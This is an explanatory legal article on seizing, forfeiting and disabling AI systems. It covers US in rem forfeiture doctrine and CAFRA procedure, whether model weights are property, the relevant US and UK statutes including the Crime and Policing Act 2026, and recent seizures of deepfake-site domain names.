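# Seizing, disabling and forfeiting AI systems: how far the law can act against model weights, computing hardware and autonomous agents

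## What does it mean to bring a case against a thing?

Forfeiture permanently transfers property to the state because of the property's link to an offence. Governments have used it to take smugglers' ships, drug dealers' cars, bank accounts and, more recently, internet domain names and cryptocurrency. In the United States and several other countries, the state can bring the case against the property itself without charging the owner with anything. Lawyers call such a case in rem, Latin for "against the thing", and call the thing the res. The more familiar kind of case, in personam, is brought against a person, whom the court can order to pay or to act.

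An AI system consists of model weights (the numbers, stored in files, that a trained model uses to compute its outputs), the chips and servers that run them, and the accounts and web addresses through which people reach the system. There is therefore no single object to seize, and several companies may hold the parts. Courts have had little occasion to apply forfeiture to a trained model, and the doctrine they would start from developed in cases about ships and barrels.

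The captions of old cases show how literally lawyers took the idea. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the defendant was the wine. The government charged that someone had exported Malaga wine from New York as sherry to collect the drawback, a refund of customs duty on re-exported goods. Two merchants, Hazard and Williams, claimed the casks through an agent, who swore that they were the owners, and a jury found for them. The government then objected that the wine really belonged to a man named Charles Hall. Justice Joseph Story answered that the objection came too late. A claimant needs a property interest in the thing to enter the case and must swear to that interest at the outset, which is when the government may dispute it. Once the government goes on to argue about the wine, it has accepted that the claimant belongs in court. If the claimant later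 turned out to have no title, the court could keep the casks until the true owner appeared.

The owner's identity, where a case in personam begins, was therefore a preliminary matter here. Unlike defendants in such a case, Hazard and Williams could lose only the wine, because the court was deciding rights in the 422 casks and had no claim before it against either man.

### From the deodand to the drug laws

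The Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2023), a survey written for the US Congress, traces modern forfeiture to English statutes against smuggling and the evasion of duties, under which officials took the cargo and the ship. Histories of forfeiture often begin with the deodand, an object that had caused a person's death, such as an ox or a cart. In early English law the Crown confiscated the object and spent the proceeds on religious and charitable purposes, though the owner could keep it by paying its value. The deodand is probably not the main ancestor of modern forfeiture, as the survey finds that deodands had fallen out of use in America by about the time of the Revolution. A separate English practice, forfeiture of estate, stripped convicted traitors and felons of all they owned. The US Constitution restricted it for treason, and Congress restricted it for other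 crimes in 1790.

*The Palmyra* (1827), a U.S. Supreme Court case, is the leading early American statement of the in rem idea. The Palmyra was an armed brig that sailed as a privateer, a private warship, under a commission from the King of Spain. In August 1822 a US Navy vessel, the Grampus, captured it and sent it to Charleston, where the government asked a court to condemn it under an 1819 statute on piracy. The claimants argued that the government first had to convict the crew. Story, again writing for the Court, agreed that a felon's goods passed to the Crown at common law only on conviction, but said this rule had never applied to statutory forfeitures of ships and cargo. In those cases, he wrote, the thing is "primarily considered as the offender", or at least the offence belongs to the thing before it belongs to any person. He also reasoned that Congress had provided no personal punishment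 for the "piratical aggression" in the statute, so forfeiture could never happen if it had to wait for a conviction.

The claimants still got their ship back, because the justices divided on whether the facts justified condemnation, which left the lower court's acquittal of the brig in place. But the justices unanimously struck out an award of $10,288.58 in damages for the capture, because the navy had good grounds for suspicion.

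Justice Clarence Thomas gave the usual justification for the fiction that a thing can be a defendant in a 2017 statement in *Leonard v. Texas*, a case about $201,100 in a safe. In an extract on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, he explains that proceeding in rem was "often justified by necessity", because the person responsible for customs offences or piracy was frequently overseas, where American courts had no power over him, while the ship was in the harbour, within their reach. Proceeding in rem also works when the owner is unknown or several people claim ownership. As Colgan notes in *Of Guilty Property and Civil/Remedial Punishment*, it also let the government use civil procedure, with none of the protections of a criminal trial.

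This reasoning does not require the thing to have a mind. In 1931 the Supreme Court described the property in a forfeiture case as condemned "as though it were conscious instead of inanimate and insentient", and called this a legal fiction. An AI model that plans and acts by itself is therefore neither a better nor a worse defendant in rem than a cask of wine. The case depends on whether a statute makes the property forfeitable and whether a court can get control of it.

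For most of American history these statutes dealt with narrow subjects such as customs. In the 1970s and 1980s, Congress and the state legislatures extended forfeiture to the drug trade and then well beyond it. The legal scholar Caleb Nelson, in *The Constitutionality of Civil Forfeiture* (2016), cites a Justice Department estimate of more than 140 federal civil forfeiture statutes by 1998. The sums vary widely from year to year. The department took in almost $4 billion through civil forfeiture in fiscal 2014 and under $500 million in fiscal 2015. Complaints about the treatment of innocent owners, and about police forces keeping what they seize, led Congress to pass the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000 (CAFRA). It is still disputed whether the old customs practice can justify the modern one under the Constitution. Nelson broadly sides with the statutes, while Thomas is sceptical.

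### Seizing, forfeiting, destroying, disabling

"Taking down" an AI system can mean any of several acts with different legal effects. Seizure gives the government control of property, usually temporarily, without deciding who owns it. Forfeiture transfers ownership to the government. Depending on the statute, officials may then destroy the property, sell it or put it to government use. If a model's weights were forfeited, the government would own them and could in principle run the model.

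Destruction does not require forfeiture, since a court can order an owner to delete files that the government never held. A disabling order is narrower. It requires someone to stop running a model, or to stop giving others access to it, but does not change who owns the model.

Forfeiture law has something close to a disabling order, in the form of a court order that restrains an owner from moving or damaging property. The IRS's *Civil Seizure and Forfeiture* (2026), the US tax agency's manual for its criminal investigators, sets out when a court may make one. Once the government has filed its forfeiture case, the court can make such an order to preserve the property. Before the case is filed, the court must normally hear the people affected and find a "substantial probability" that the government will win and that the property will otherwise disappear. It must also find that the need for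 the order outweighs the hardship. The Department of Justice's *Asset Forfeiture Policy Manual* (2025) tells prosecutors to consider, before any seizure, whether such an order would be enough. But these orders are meant to keep property available for forfeiture later, so they would not suit a government that wanted a model switched off and had no interest in owning it.

### Administrative, civil and criminal forfeiture

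Administrative forfeiture is one of three routes from seizure to forfeiture under federal law. The agency that seized the property declares it forfeited, and a judge gets involved only if someone files a claim. Agencies can use this route for cash in any amount and for most other personal property worth up to $500,000, but never for land or buildings. Commentators cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that over 80 per cent of federal civil forfeitures are administrative. Some think this is because the property was tied to crime and the owners have no defence. Nelson also records the view that many owners with a good case cannot protect their property, and that a court fight may cost more than the property is worth. A single AI server might fall under the $500,000 ceiling, but a compute cluster (many AI chips linked together to train or run models) would not.

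Civil judicial forfeiture is a full in rem lawsuit, in which the property is the defendant and a judge presides. It does not require a conviction, and the government may pursue it even after a prosecution fails.

Criminal forfeiture is in personam, meaning that the case is against a person. It is part of the sentence, so it requires a convicted defendant and reaches only that defendant's interest in the property. Under the racketeering and drug statutes, if the tainted property has disappeared, lost much of its value or been moved beyond the court's jurisdiction, the judge can order the defendant to give up other property of equal value. A civil case doesn't allow this substitution, because it is brought against one particular thing. However, criminal forfeiture is usually unavailable if the owner is unknown, dead or out of reach.

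### A civil case, step by step

Suppose a customer of a hosting company uses the company's $300,000 server to launder money, and federal agents find out. The government must start any civil forfeiture within five years of discovering the offence or within two years of discovering the server's involvement, whichever is later.

The first step is normally a seizure warrant. A law enforcement agent swears to facts that amount to probable cause, a judge issues the warrant in the same way as a search warrant, and agents then take the server.

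Most of the procedure described below comes from CAFRA (18 U.S.C. § 983). The agency has 60 days from the seizure to send written notice to those with an interest in the server, though it can get extensions if notice would, for example, endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. It also posts notice of the seizure on a government website for 30 days. If the agency doesn't send written notice in time, it must return the server to the person it was seized from, but it may begin forfeiture proceedings later. It need not return contraband, meaning property that is unlawful to possess at all.

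The hosting company can now file a claim, and the notice letter must give it at least 35 days from the date of mailing to do so. The company must identify the property and its interest in it under oath, much as the wine merchants' agent had to do, but it need not post a bond. If nobody files a claim, the agency declares the server forfeited, which ends the matter. If someone files a valid claim, the administrative process stops and the agency sends the case to a federal prosecutor.

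The prosecutor then has 90 days, which a court may extend, to file a complaint against the server, return it, or obtain an indictment that lists it as forfeitable and take steps to keep custody of it. Missing this deadline has a more serious consequence than missing the one for notice, because the government loses the right to forfeit the server civilly for that offence. After the complaint is filed, the clerk of the court issues a warrant of arrest in rem. The IRS manual treats this warrant as necessary even when the server is already in a government warehouse, because it gives the court jurisdiction over the server. The company files a second claim, with the court, within 30 days of service and answers the complaint within 20 days after that.

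At trial the government must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, show it is more likely than not) that the server is forfeitable. It may use evidence that it gathered after filing. If it argues that the server is "facilitating property", meaning property someone used to commit a crime or make one easier, it must also show a "substantial connection" between the server and the offence. A server that processed the illegal transfers every day would presumably meet that test, but one that held an unrelated backup of the customer's files might not.

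The government can also seek forfeiture of proceeds, meaning property obtained through an offence or traceable to what was obtained. It must normally trace the proceeds to the specific item named in the case. Congress relaxed this requirement for cash, bank deposits, bearer instruments and precious metals. For a year after the offence, the government may instead take identical property found in the same place or account. Chips are not on that list, so the government cannot take one processor in place of a missing one of the same make.

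The hosting company's best hope is the innocent-owner defence, which it must prove, again by a preponderance of the evidence. Someone who owned the property at the time of the offence succeeds by showing either that they did not know of the conduct or that, on learning of it, they did all they reasonably could to stop that use of the property. The U.S. Code gives the examples of promptly telling the police and revoking the wrongdoer's permission to use the property. For a hosting company that learned of the conduct, the defence would depend on how fast it reported the customer and shut the account. Someone who acquired the property after the offence must instead have been a genuine buyer for value with no reason to suspect that it was forfeitable. Someone who received it as a gift or downloaded it for free would seem to fail that test, apart from a narrow exception for family homes. Nobody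 can use the innocent-owner defence to keep contraband.

"Owner" here covers tenants under a lease and lenders with a recorded security interest, so a bank that financed a rack of chips can defend its share. It excludes unsecured creditors, and courts have held that it also excludes shareholders in the company that owns the property. If an innocent owner has only a part interest, the court can divide the property, compensate the owner after a sale, or let the owner keep it subject to a government lien.

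If the government wins, the court enters a judgment of forfeiture and the server belongs to the United States.

Congress exempted several bodies of law from CAFRA, including the customs and tax laws and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is the legal basis for many sanctions. Nelson notes that in customs cases the claimant can still bear the burden of proof. If officers seize a company's chips at the border, the company may therefore have weaker protection than the hosting company in the example.

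### The parts of an AI system

A forfeiture complaint has to describe the property with reasonable particularity and state where it was seized. The phrase "an AI system" would do neither, so prosecutors would have to name the system's parts. Being intangible does not by itself rule a part out. The Congressional Research Service notes a 1999 appeal decision that a doctor's licence to practise medicine was forfeitable, and the Department of Justice manual mentions computers, domain names, intellectual property and cryptocurrency among the assets its lawyers may pursue. It is harder to say whether any forfeiture statute covers model weights.

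For each part, it matters who holds it as well as who owns it. A court hearing a case in rem needs either possession of the thing or constructive control, which is power over the thing through a holder who will obey the court. With data, the company that receives the order is often not the owner.

| Part | What it is | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | The stored numbers of a trained model | The developer, on its own or rented storage; for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, everyone with a copy |
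| Code | Programs that train the model, run it or connect it to tools | The developer and the site that hosts the code; anyone, if it is open source |
| Chips | The processors that do the computing | A cloud company, a data-centre operator or the developer |
| Servers | The machines that contain the chips and storage | The same companies, often in a building with a different owner |
| Domain names | The web addresses through which users reach the system | The registrant has the use of the name; a registrar manages it and a registry keeps the master record |
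| Cloud accounts | Rented computing and storage | The customer controls the account; the provider controls the machines and can suspend it |
| Credentials | Passwords and keys that open accounts and services | The operator and the agent's own software; the issuing company can usually cancel them |
| Wallets | The keys that control cryptocurrency | Whoever has the private key, or an exchange that keeps it for a customer |
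| A running agent | A model connected to tools and accounts so that it can carry out tasks itself | No single holder: the operator has the accounts, a cloud company runs the process, and the model may run on a third company's servers |

Some rows are better candidates for the res than others. A server is as easy to arrest as a cask. A credential is worth little in itself, and a government that wants to stop its use will probably do better to have the issuer cancel it than to forfeit it. A running agent is harder to seize because it is a process spread over other people's machines, and there may be no place of seizure to write in the complaint. Prosecutors pursuing an agent would most likely name the server, cloud account and wallet it depends on.

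## Are model weights property that can be forfeited?

Forfeiture statutes apply to "property", so a prosecutor who names a set of weights in a complaint must be able to show that weights are property and find a statute that connects them to an offence. No leading case forfeits model weights by name. Unreported orders may exist, and courts may well have forfeited laptops and servers with models on them, because an order for a computer also covers its files without listing them. Whether weights themselves can be forfeited has to be worked out from the wording of the statutes and from cases about other intangibles.

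The intangibility of weights is a minor obstacle to forfeiture, given the decision about the doctor's licence. The racketeering statute, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, expressly covers "tangible and intangible personal property, including rights, privileges, interests, claims and securities". A bigger problem is that "weights" can mean either a copy stored on a particular disk or the information in that copy, which can be on many disks at once. A court can order a copy forfeited without deciding who owns the information, or whether anyone does.

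### When an intangible thing is property

American lawyers usually start with a dispute over the domain name sex.com, which Gary Kremen registered in 1994. Stephen Cohen sent a forged letter to the registrar, Network Solutions, which transferred the name to him. Kremen won a $65 million judgment against Cohen, but Cohen wired money offshore and disappeared. Kremen then sued Network Solutions for conversion, the civil wrong of disposing of someone else's property.

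In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the registrar could be liable. The opinion applies a three-part test for intangible property. The interest must be precisely definable, one person must be able to possess or control it exclusively, and the supposed owner must have a legitimate claim to that exclusivity. A domain name meets the test because the registrant alone decides where visitors who type the name end up, and registering it resembles staking a claim to land at the title office.

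Secret weights seem to pass the test too. They are a fixed list of numbers, and a short digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy. A developer that keeps the file on locked-down servers has exclusive control of it as long as its security holds. The developer also trained the model, usually at great expense, so its claim to exclusivity is at least as good as that of Kremen, who paid nothing for the domain name.

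Kozinski's survey of earlier cases also helps the developer. California courts had allowed conversion claims over customer lists and bootleg recordings, and a federal appeals court applying California law had accepted that confidential information could support such a claim. In a 1941 California case, someone had destroyed index cards containing customer details, and the owner recovered the value of the lost information as well as the cards. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court similarly held that a newspaper's confidential business information was property under the federal fraud statutes.

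It is less clear that a bare copy counts. The confidential-information case that Kozinski cited, *FMC v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1990), involved an owner who had lost the use of its documents, and the court thought that taking a copy would not ordinarily be conversion if the owner still had the original. The bootleg recordings support the opposite view, since the record company still had its masters. Forfeiture may avoid this difficulty because a forfeiture statute depends on whether the thing in the defendant's hands is property and how it got there, rather than on what the owner lost, as conversion does.

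In *Of Process and Product*, Schottenstein (2009) objected that Kozinski's definition of property includes benefits that the law has deliberately excluded, and omits interests that a court should weigh before calling something property. This matters for weights because property status gives a developer a claim against anyone who steals them, but also makes them something the government can take.

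### Software that nobody can own

The main authority against treating software as property is a sanctions case about Tornado Cash, open-source software on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that a network of computers maintains. Tornado Cash pools the cryptocurrency of many users and lets each withdraw to a new address, which hides where the funds came from. The US Treasury put it on a sanctions list in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six other users sued, including one who had wanted to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort.

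*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned a statute that lets the government block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Judge Don Willett held for the Fifth Circuit that at least twenty smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on the blockchain, were not property. Their developers had permanently given up the power to change or remove them in 2020, in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. Willett reasoned that property ordinarily means something capable of being owned, and that ownership requires at least some dominion over the thing. Nobody could exclude anyone from these contracts, which kept running despite the sanctions. Contracts that the developers could still change were different, because the developers could disconnect them.

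*Van Loon* did not interpret a forfeiture statute, and it binds only the federal courts of Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. But Willett relied on dictionaries, Blackstone and Supreme Court cases about ownership in general, so a claimant could use the same reasoning to contest what counts as "any property, real or personal" in forfeiture law.

The most likely result is that each copy of an open-weight model is property and the released model as a whole is not. A prosecutor could then forfeit the copy on a defendant's server, but not the released model itself. Released weights resemble the smart contracts in *Van Loon* in that the developer cannot recall them or stop a stranger from running them. However, those contracts ran on a shared network where nobody could switch them off, whereas every downloaded copy of a model is on a machine whose operator can delete it, lock it or sell the disk.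 A system that its makers had deployed on a blockchain, with no way for anyone to alter or remove it, would be much closer to *Van Loon*.

A developer might keep some rights in a model after releasing it. Willett distinguished the smart contracts from patents and copyrights, which both sides accepted as property. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because an automated process produces them, and trade-secret protection ends when they are published.

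English law has had a different difficulty, because it traditionally recognised only two kinds of personal property, things a person can physically possess and rights enforceable only by suing, such as debts. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can be the object of property rights even if it is neither. Parliament left the courts to decide which things qualify. The Law Commission, which proposed the reform, was mainly concerned with crypto-tokens and treated it as important whether one person's use of a thing prevents another's. Model weights are a poor fit because a person can give someone a copy and keep their own, which they cannot do with a token.

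English criminal courts have also refused to treat confidential information as something a person can steal. In *Oxford v Moss*, decided in the late 1970s, a student who obtained an examination paper in advance was not guilty of stealing the information in it. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 defines property more widely, to include "other intangible or incorporeal property", but a court would still have to decide whether information is property of any kind.

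### The American statutes

The government has no general power to forfeit property just because it is dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service, legislatures choose which crimes trigger forfeiture and what property can be forfeited for each, and their choices vary greatly. Several federal statutes could apply to a model, apart from the export-control laws, which matter mostly for chips.

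The broadest forfeiture provision, 18 U.S.C. § 981(a)(1)(C), covers property that "constitutes or is derived from proceeds traceable to" a long list of federal crimes, including computer intrusion, wire fraud and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone committed one of these crimes and that the weights came from it. If a hacker copied the weights from a laboratory, the link is direct, because the statute defines the proceeds of unlawful activities as "property of any kind obtained directly or indirectly" through the offence.

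Weights can also be linked to a crime through the money that paid for them. Suppose the founders of a start-up lie to investors about its revenue, raise $50 million and spend it all on the computing time and salaries needed to train a model. A prosecutor could argue that the weights derive from the fraud, just as a house built with the money would. If half the training budget had come from honest customers, the government would probably have a claim to only part of the model's value, and a court cannot usefully divide the file.

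Section 981(a)(1)(A) separately allows forfeiture of property "involved in a transaction or attempted transaction in violation of" the money laundering statutes. Courts have read "involved in" to cover not only proceeds but also property that helped to carry out the laundering. If a launderer trained a model to split payments into amounts that banks' monitoring systems would miss, prosecutors would first have to prove the laundering, which normally means proving that a person knew the money came from crime. They would then have to show the "substantial connection" between the weights and the offence that CAFRA requires for facilitating property. Weights built for laundering would probably meet that requirement, but those of a general-purpose model that the launderer also used to draft emails probably would not.

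The laundering case is simpler when a criminal buys a set of weights. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1957, it is an offence to knowingly spend more than $10,000 of criminal proceeds through a bank, whatever the money buys. The weights would then be property bought in an illegal transaction, and it wouldn't matter what the model did.

The federal computer-crime statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is a closer fit for a model used as a hacking tool. Under subsection (i), a court sentencing a hacker must order forfeiture of the hacker's interest in personal property that someone used, or meant to use, to carry out the offence or make it easier, along with any proceeds. Prosecutors would need a conviction and evidence that the hacker used the model in the offence, such as logs of it writing the code that broke into the victim's network. Subsection (j) lists the same kinds of property without limiting forfeiture to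 the convicted person's interest. But it opens with "For purposes of subsection (i)", so it is doubtful that prosecutors could use it to take a hacking tool without a conviction.

The court can forfeit only the hacker's own interest in the property. A hacker who pays for access to a commercial model has an account and perhaps some unused credit, but the weights belong to the developer and can't be forfeited because a customer is convicted. A hacker who downloaded an open-weight model does have an interest in that copy, so the court can take it, but this doesn't affect any other copy.

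For intellectual-property crime, 18 U.S.C. § 2323 allows civil and criminal forfeiture of "any article, the making or trafficking of which is, prohibited" under the criminal copyright, counterfeiting and trade-secret statutes, of property used "in any manner or part" to commit those offences, and of the proceeds. When the case is over, the court must normally order infringing articles to be destroyed or otherwise lawfully disposed of, unless a federal agency requests something else. A government that wanted to destroy a model rather than own it would find this more convenient than the ordinary forfeiture rules.

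Section 2323 is hard to use because the crime is hard to prove. For trade-secret theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the owner would suffer. They must also show that the owner took "reasonable measures" to keep the weights secret, which rules out open-weight models and might rule out a laboratory with careless security. Criminal copyright infringement must be wilful, so losing an ordinary civil suit over training data would not by itself expose a developer's weights to forfeiture under this section. Even if prosecutors proved criminal infringement, they might still have to show that the weights contain copies of the protected works, and whether they do is disputed.

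The child-abuse statutes probably give prosecutors their easiest case for forfeiting weights. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2253, a person convicted of certain offences involving child abuse images forfeits the images, anything that contains them, the proceeds, and property "used or intended to be used to commit or to promote the commission of" the offence. Under § 2254, the government can pursue the same property in a civil case. Someone who fine-tunes an image model (trains it further for a narrower purpose) to make illegal images of real children has used the weights to commit the crime. Prosecutors would have to prove that the images were illegal and that this model produced them, but not anything about what the weights contain.

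A more ambitious argument, which seems a stretch, is that the weights are themselves an illegal image. The chapter's definition of "visual depiction" includes stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image", and an image model turns numbers into pictures. If a court accepted the argument, the weights would be contraband and even an innocent owner could not keep them. But opening a compressed photograph yields one picture, which was already in the file, whereas a model's output depends on the user's prompt and a random starting point, and the same weights could also produce lawful pictures. The government has little need for the argument because the provision on property used in the offence covers the same file.

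### Britain makes some models unlawful to possess

All these American grounds make weights forfeitable because of where they came from or what someone did with them. An older approach makes the thing itself contraband. The Congressional Research Service lists wiretapping equipment, unlawful explosives and spirits without a tax stamp as examples. Britain has now taken this approach to a class of AI models.

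Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years. The definition of "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service", and weights are plainly information in electronic form. Prosecutors therefore don't have to argue about whether a model is an article, a document or property.

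The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that before the Act, abuse images were illegal, including AI-generated ones, but models tuned to produce them were not. Offenders were training ordinary models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

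Prosecutors would have to prove that someone made or adapted the model for this use. A general image model that can produce such images, but was not designed or altered to do so, should fall outside the offence, and according to the factsheet the offence will not criminalise AI developers. But the Act does not exempt developers as such, so their protection comes from the words "made or adapted" and from the defences. One defence is that the person neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the model was. Another covers people who received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Online hosts are not liable if they did not know what a user had stored with them and promptly removed it once they did. A difficult case will be an image model whose maker removed the safety filters for no stated reason and released it to people who use it to make abuse images.

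Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a nudification tool, which is something that a reasonable person would consider to be for making fake intimate images of people. The section uses the same definition of "thing", and the maximum sentence is three years. A person has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. Possession is not an offence, so someone who only keeps a nudification model on a laptop does not break this law.

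Only section 99 is known to be in force. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and ministers brought section 99 into force on 29 June with a first group of provisions. In October the Home Office published guidance for the police on the new offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 "prospective" in late August, and a Ministry of Justice circular about newly commenced offences, which Powell reported in *MOJ circular* in November, did not list it.

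Neither section contains a forfeiture power. An English court would instead use a deprivation order under the Sentencing Act 2020, which removes a convicted offender's rights in property they used, or meant to use, for an offence. The court can also make the order where the offence consists of unlawfully possessing the property, as a section 72 offence would. The police must have lawfully seized the property, or the offender must have possessed or controlled it when arrested or summonsed.

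These orders plainly cover devices, and an offender who loses a laptop loses the models on it. It is less clear whether a court can make an order against a file alone, such as weights in a rented cloud account. The general power refers to "property" without mentioning files, and it is uncertain whether English law treats information as property. A 2025 amendment on requesting fake intimate images suggests that files can qualify, because it treats the image, and separately anything containing it, as property the offender used for the offence. A court could reason the same way about a weight file, but Parliament has not made an equivalent provision for image generators.

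### An example: stolen and fine-tuned weights

Suppose an engineer copies the secret weights of a laboratory's best model to rented cloud storage. The engineer fine-tunes the copy on legal documents bought honestly from a publisher and sells access to the resulting legal assistant. The sales earn $2 million, and the engineer spends $500,000 of it on chips.

It is awkward to call the weights "stolen", because the laboratory still has its file. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, uploaded the bank's secret trading code to a server in Germany shortly before leaving for a new job. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned his conviction under the National Stolen Property Act, which covers "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money". The court held that purely intangible code was none of these, and that Aleynikov had not deprived the bank of its use. Prosecutors would therefore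 do better to charge the engineer with trade-secret theft, and also with computer intrusion if the engineer had no right to enter the system that held the weights. The engineer stole the secret, and the files would then divide roughly as follows.

| File or asset | Likely position in a US forfeiture case |
|---|---|
| The laboratory's original weights | Not forfeitable; they remain the laboratory's |
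| The engineer's exact copy | Direct proceeds of the theft |
| The fine-tuned weights | Derived from the proceeds |
| A separate file holding only the fine-tuning changes | Probably derived from the proceeds, because the engineer trained it against the stolen copy |
| The publisher's legal documents | Not proceeds; perhaps property used in the offence |
| The $2 million and the chips | Proceeds, and property traceable to them |

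The engineer is unlikely to avoid forfeiture by arguing that the fine-tuned model is partly the engineer's own work. The definition of proceeds for this kind of crime is "not limited to the net gain or profit", so a thief gets no credit for labour or electricity. A rule about physical goods leads to the same result. In *Silsbury v. McCoon* (1850), New York's highest court held that when a wilful wrongdoer distils another man's corn into whiskey, the whiskey belongs to the owner of the corn. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory, unlike the owner of the corn, still has its original weights.

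The government's case gets weaker as the engineer's model retains less of the original file. Instead of fine-tuning the copy, the engineer could use it to write millions of sample answers and train a new model on them from scratch. The new file would contain none of the laboratory's weights. A prosecutor could still call the new weights "derived from" the theft, but deciding how far that phrase extends would be harder for a court than it was with whiskey.

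Forfeiture does not by itself give the victim anything, because the property passes to the United States. The laboratory could contest the forfeiture as the true owner of the copy, if a court accepts that its rights in the secret extend to a file it never made. It could also ask the Attorney General, who has discretion to refuse, to pass on forfeited assets to cover its financial loss. If the engineer is convicted of trade-secret theft, § 2323 also requires the court to order restitution. These compensation schemes are not meant to leave a victim better off than before the crime, and the fine-tuned model might be worth more than anything the laboratory lost, so the laboratory would probably have to prove that it owned the improved model to get it.

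The laboratory may not want the copy back, since it already has the weights. It wants the other copies destroyed and compensation for any business it lost to the legal assistant. If the engineer has posted the weights online, destroying the seized copy will not restore the secret. The laboratory would then depend on a restitution order for the secret's value, against someone whose known assets are $1.5 million and some chips.

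## How are servers, domain names and botnets seized today?

Police who want to close an online service usually look for a company that can cut off part of it, then get a court order addressed to that company. The owner may be anonymous or abroad, and often learns of the order only when the site stops working. An AI system that people reach over the internet depends on the same kinds of companies as a website does, so seizing one would probably start the same way.

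### Repointing a domain name

A browser finds a website by looking up the numeric address for its domain name on computers called name servers. Verisign, a company in Virginia, runs the .com registry, the master list of which name servers hold the address for each .com name. Verisign can redirect every visitor to a .com name by changing that name's entry in the registry.

In June 2026, American agents used this method against CFake, a site that published deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) showing famous women naked or in sexual acts. The U.S. District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026) and the attached affidavit describe the procedure. An agent of Homeland Security Investigations looked through the site and interviewed one of the people it depicted, who confirmed that the images were fake and that she had not consented to them. The agent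 then looked up the registrant of CFAKE.COM and SOCFAKE.COM, which led to identical copies of the site, and found only a privacy service. On 5 June the agent swore the affidavit by telephone, and a magistrate judge in Newark issued the warrant the same day. Verisign had to point both names at the government's chosen name servers, so that visitors would see a seizure notice, and lock the names to prevent changes or transfers before the forfeiture case ended.

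The terms are close to standard. A Justice Department warrant addressed to Namecheap, an American registrar, has nearly the same clauses, with the FBI's name servers filled in. A .com name still depends on Verisign when the registrar is foreign, as with a name registered through GMO Internet of Tokyo that the Justice Department sought in 2026. The statute varies with the crime. In a 2024 affidavit, the Justice Department relied on the money laundering provisions and treated four domain names as facilitating property.

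The CFake affidavit relies on the criminal forfeiture provision of the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish nude digital forgeries of identifiable people without their consent. A judge can allow seizure before conviction if there is probable cause that a conviction would make the property forfeitable and an order restraining the owner might not be enough. The agent argued that without a seizure the names could go back on sale. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, this was the first domain seizure under the Act, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice on French charges. If no American prosecution follows, the names could stay locked for a long time without any court deciding who owns them.

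The warrant did not cover the server, although according to the affidavit the site was hosted in New Jersey in January. Redirecting a domain name blocks the usual route to a site but leaves its files in place. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on CFake.

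Other prosecutors have since done the same. In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney seized the domain names of 12 sites that sold sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. Ali (2026) reports in *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* that the office would keep watching in case the sites reopened under other names. This is sensible because a new name costs a few dollars and an operator who still has the files can be back within hours. The District Attorney declined to tell reporters whether arrests would follow, according to *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026). In October the FBI and French police seized two sites with child abuse material and AI deepfakes and arrested a 25-year-old whom they suspect of running them, according to *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (Johnson, 2026). The arrest probably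 does more than the seizure to keep those sites closed.

Mr. Deepfakes, the largest deepfake porn site, closed in 2025 without any known court order. In a notice quoted in 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, its operators said that a "critical service provider" had permanently cut them off and that they had lost too much data to continue. Losing the data seems to have mattered more than losing the domain name would have.

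None of these operations is known to have seized an AI model. The sites displayed or sold finished pictures, and the people who made the pictures could have used software on their own computers or someone else's service.

### Names that the government had to give back

Domain name seizures grew out of copyright enforcement. US customs officials started Operation In Our Sites in June 2010. By the end of 2013, the operation had seized more than 2,000 domain names, mostly from shops selling counterfeit goods. Two of its early seizures show what can go wrong when a judge hears only from the government.

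Dajaz1 was a hip-hop blog that officials took offline in November 2010 for linking to pirated songs. Its owner replied that record companies and artists' representatives had sent some of the songs for promotion. The government obtained several extensions of its deadline to file a forfeiture case, but they were under seal, so the owner's lawyer could not see them. It returned the domain name in December 2011, more than a year after seizing it, without filing a case.

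At the start of 2011, the US government seized the .com and .org domain names of Rojadirecta, a Spanish site that linked to streams of sports matches, although Spanish courts had found the site lawful. Its owner, Puerto 80, moved the site to addresses outside American control almost at once and asked a New York court to release the names while the case was pending. The judge refused, partly because visitors could still reach the site at its new addresses, so the owner was not suffering substantial hardship. This also suggests that the seizure did little to keep people from using the site. The government dropped the case in August 2012 and returned the names.

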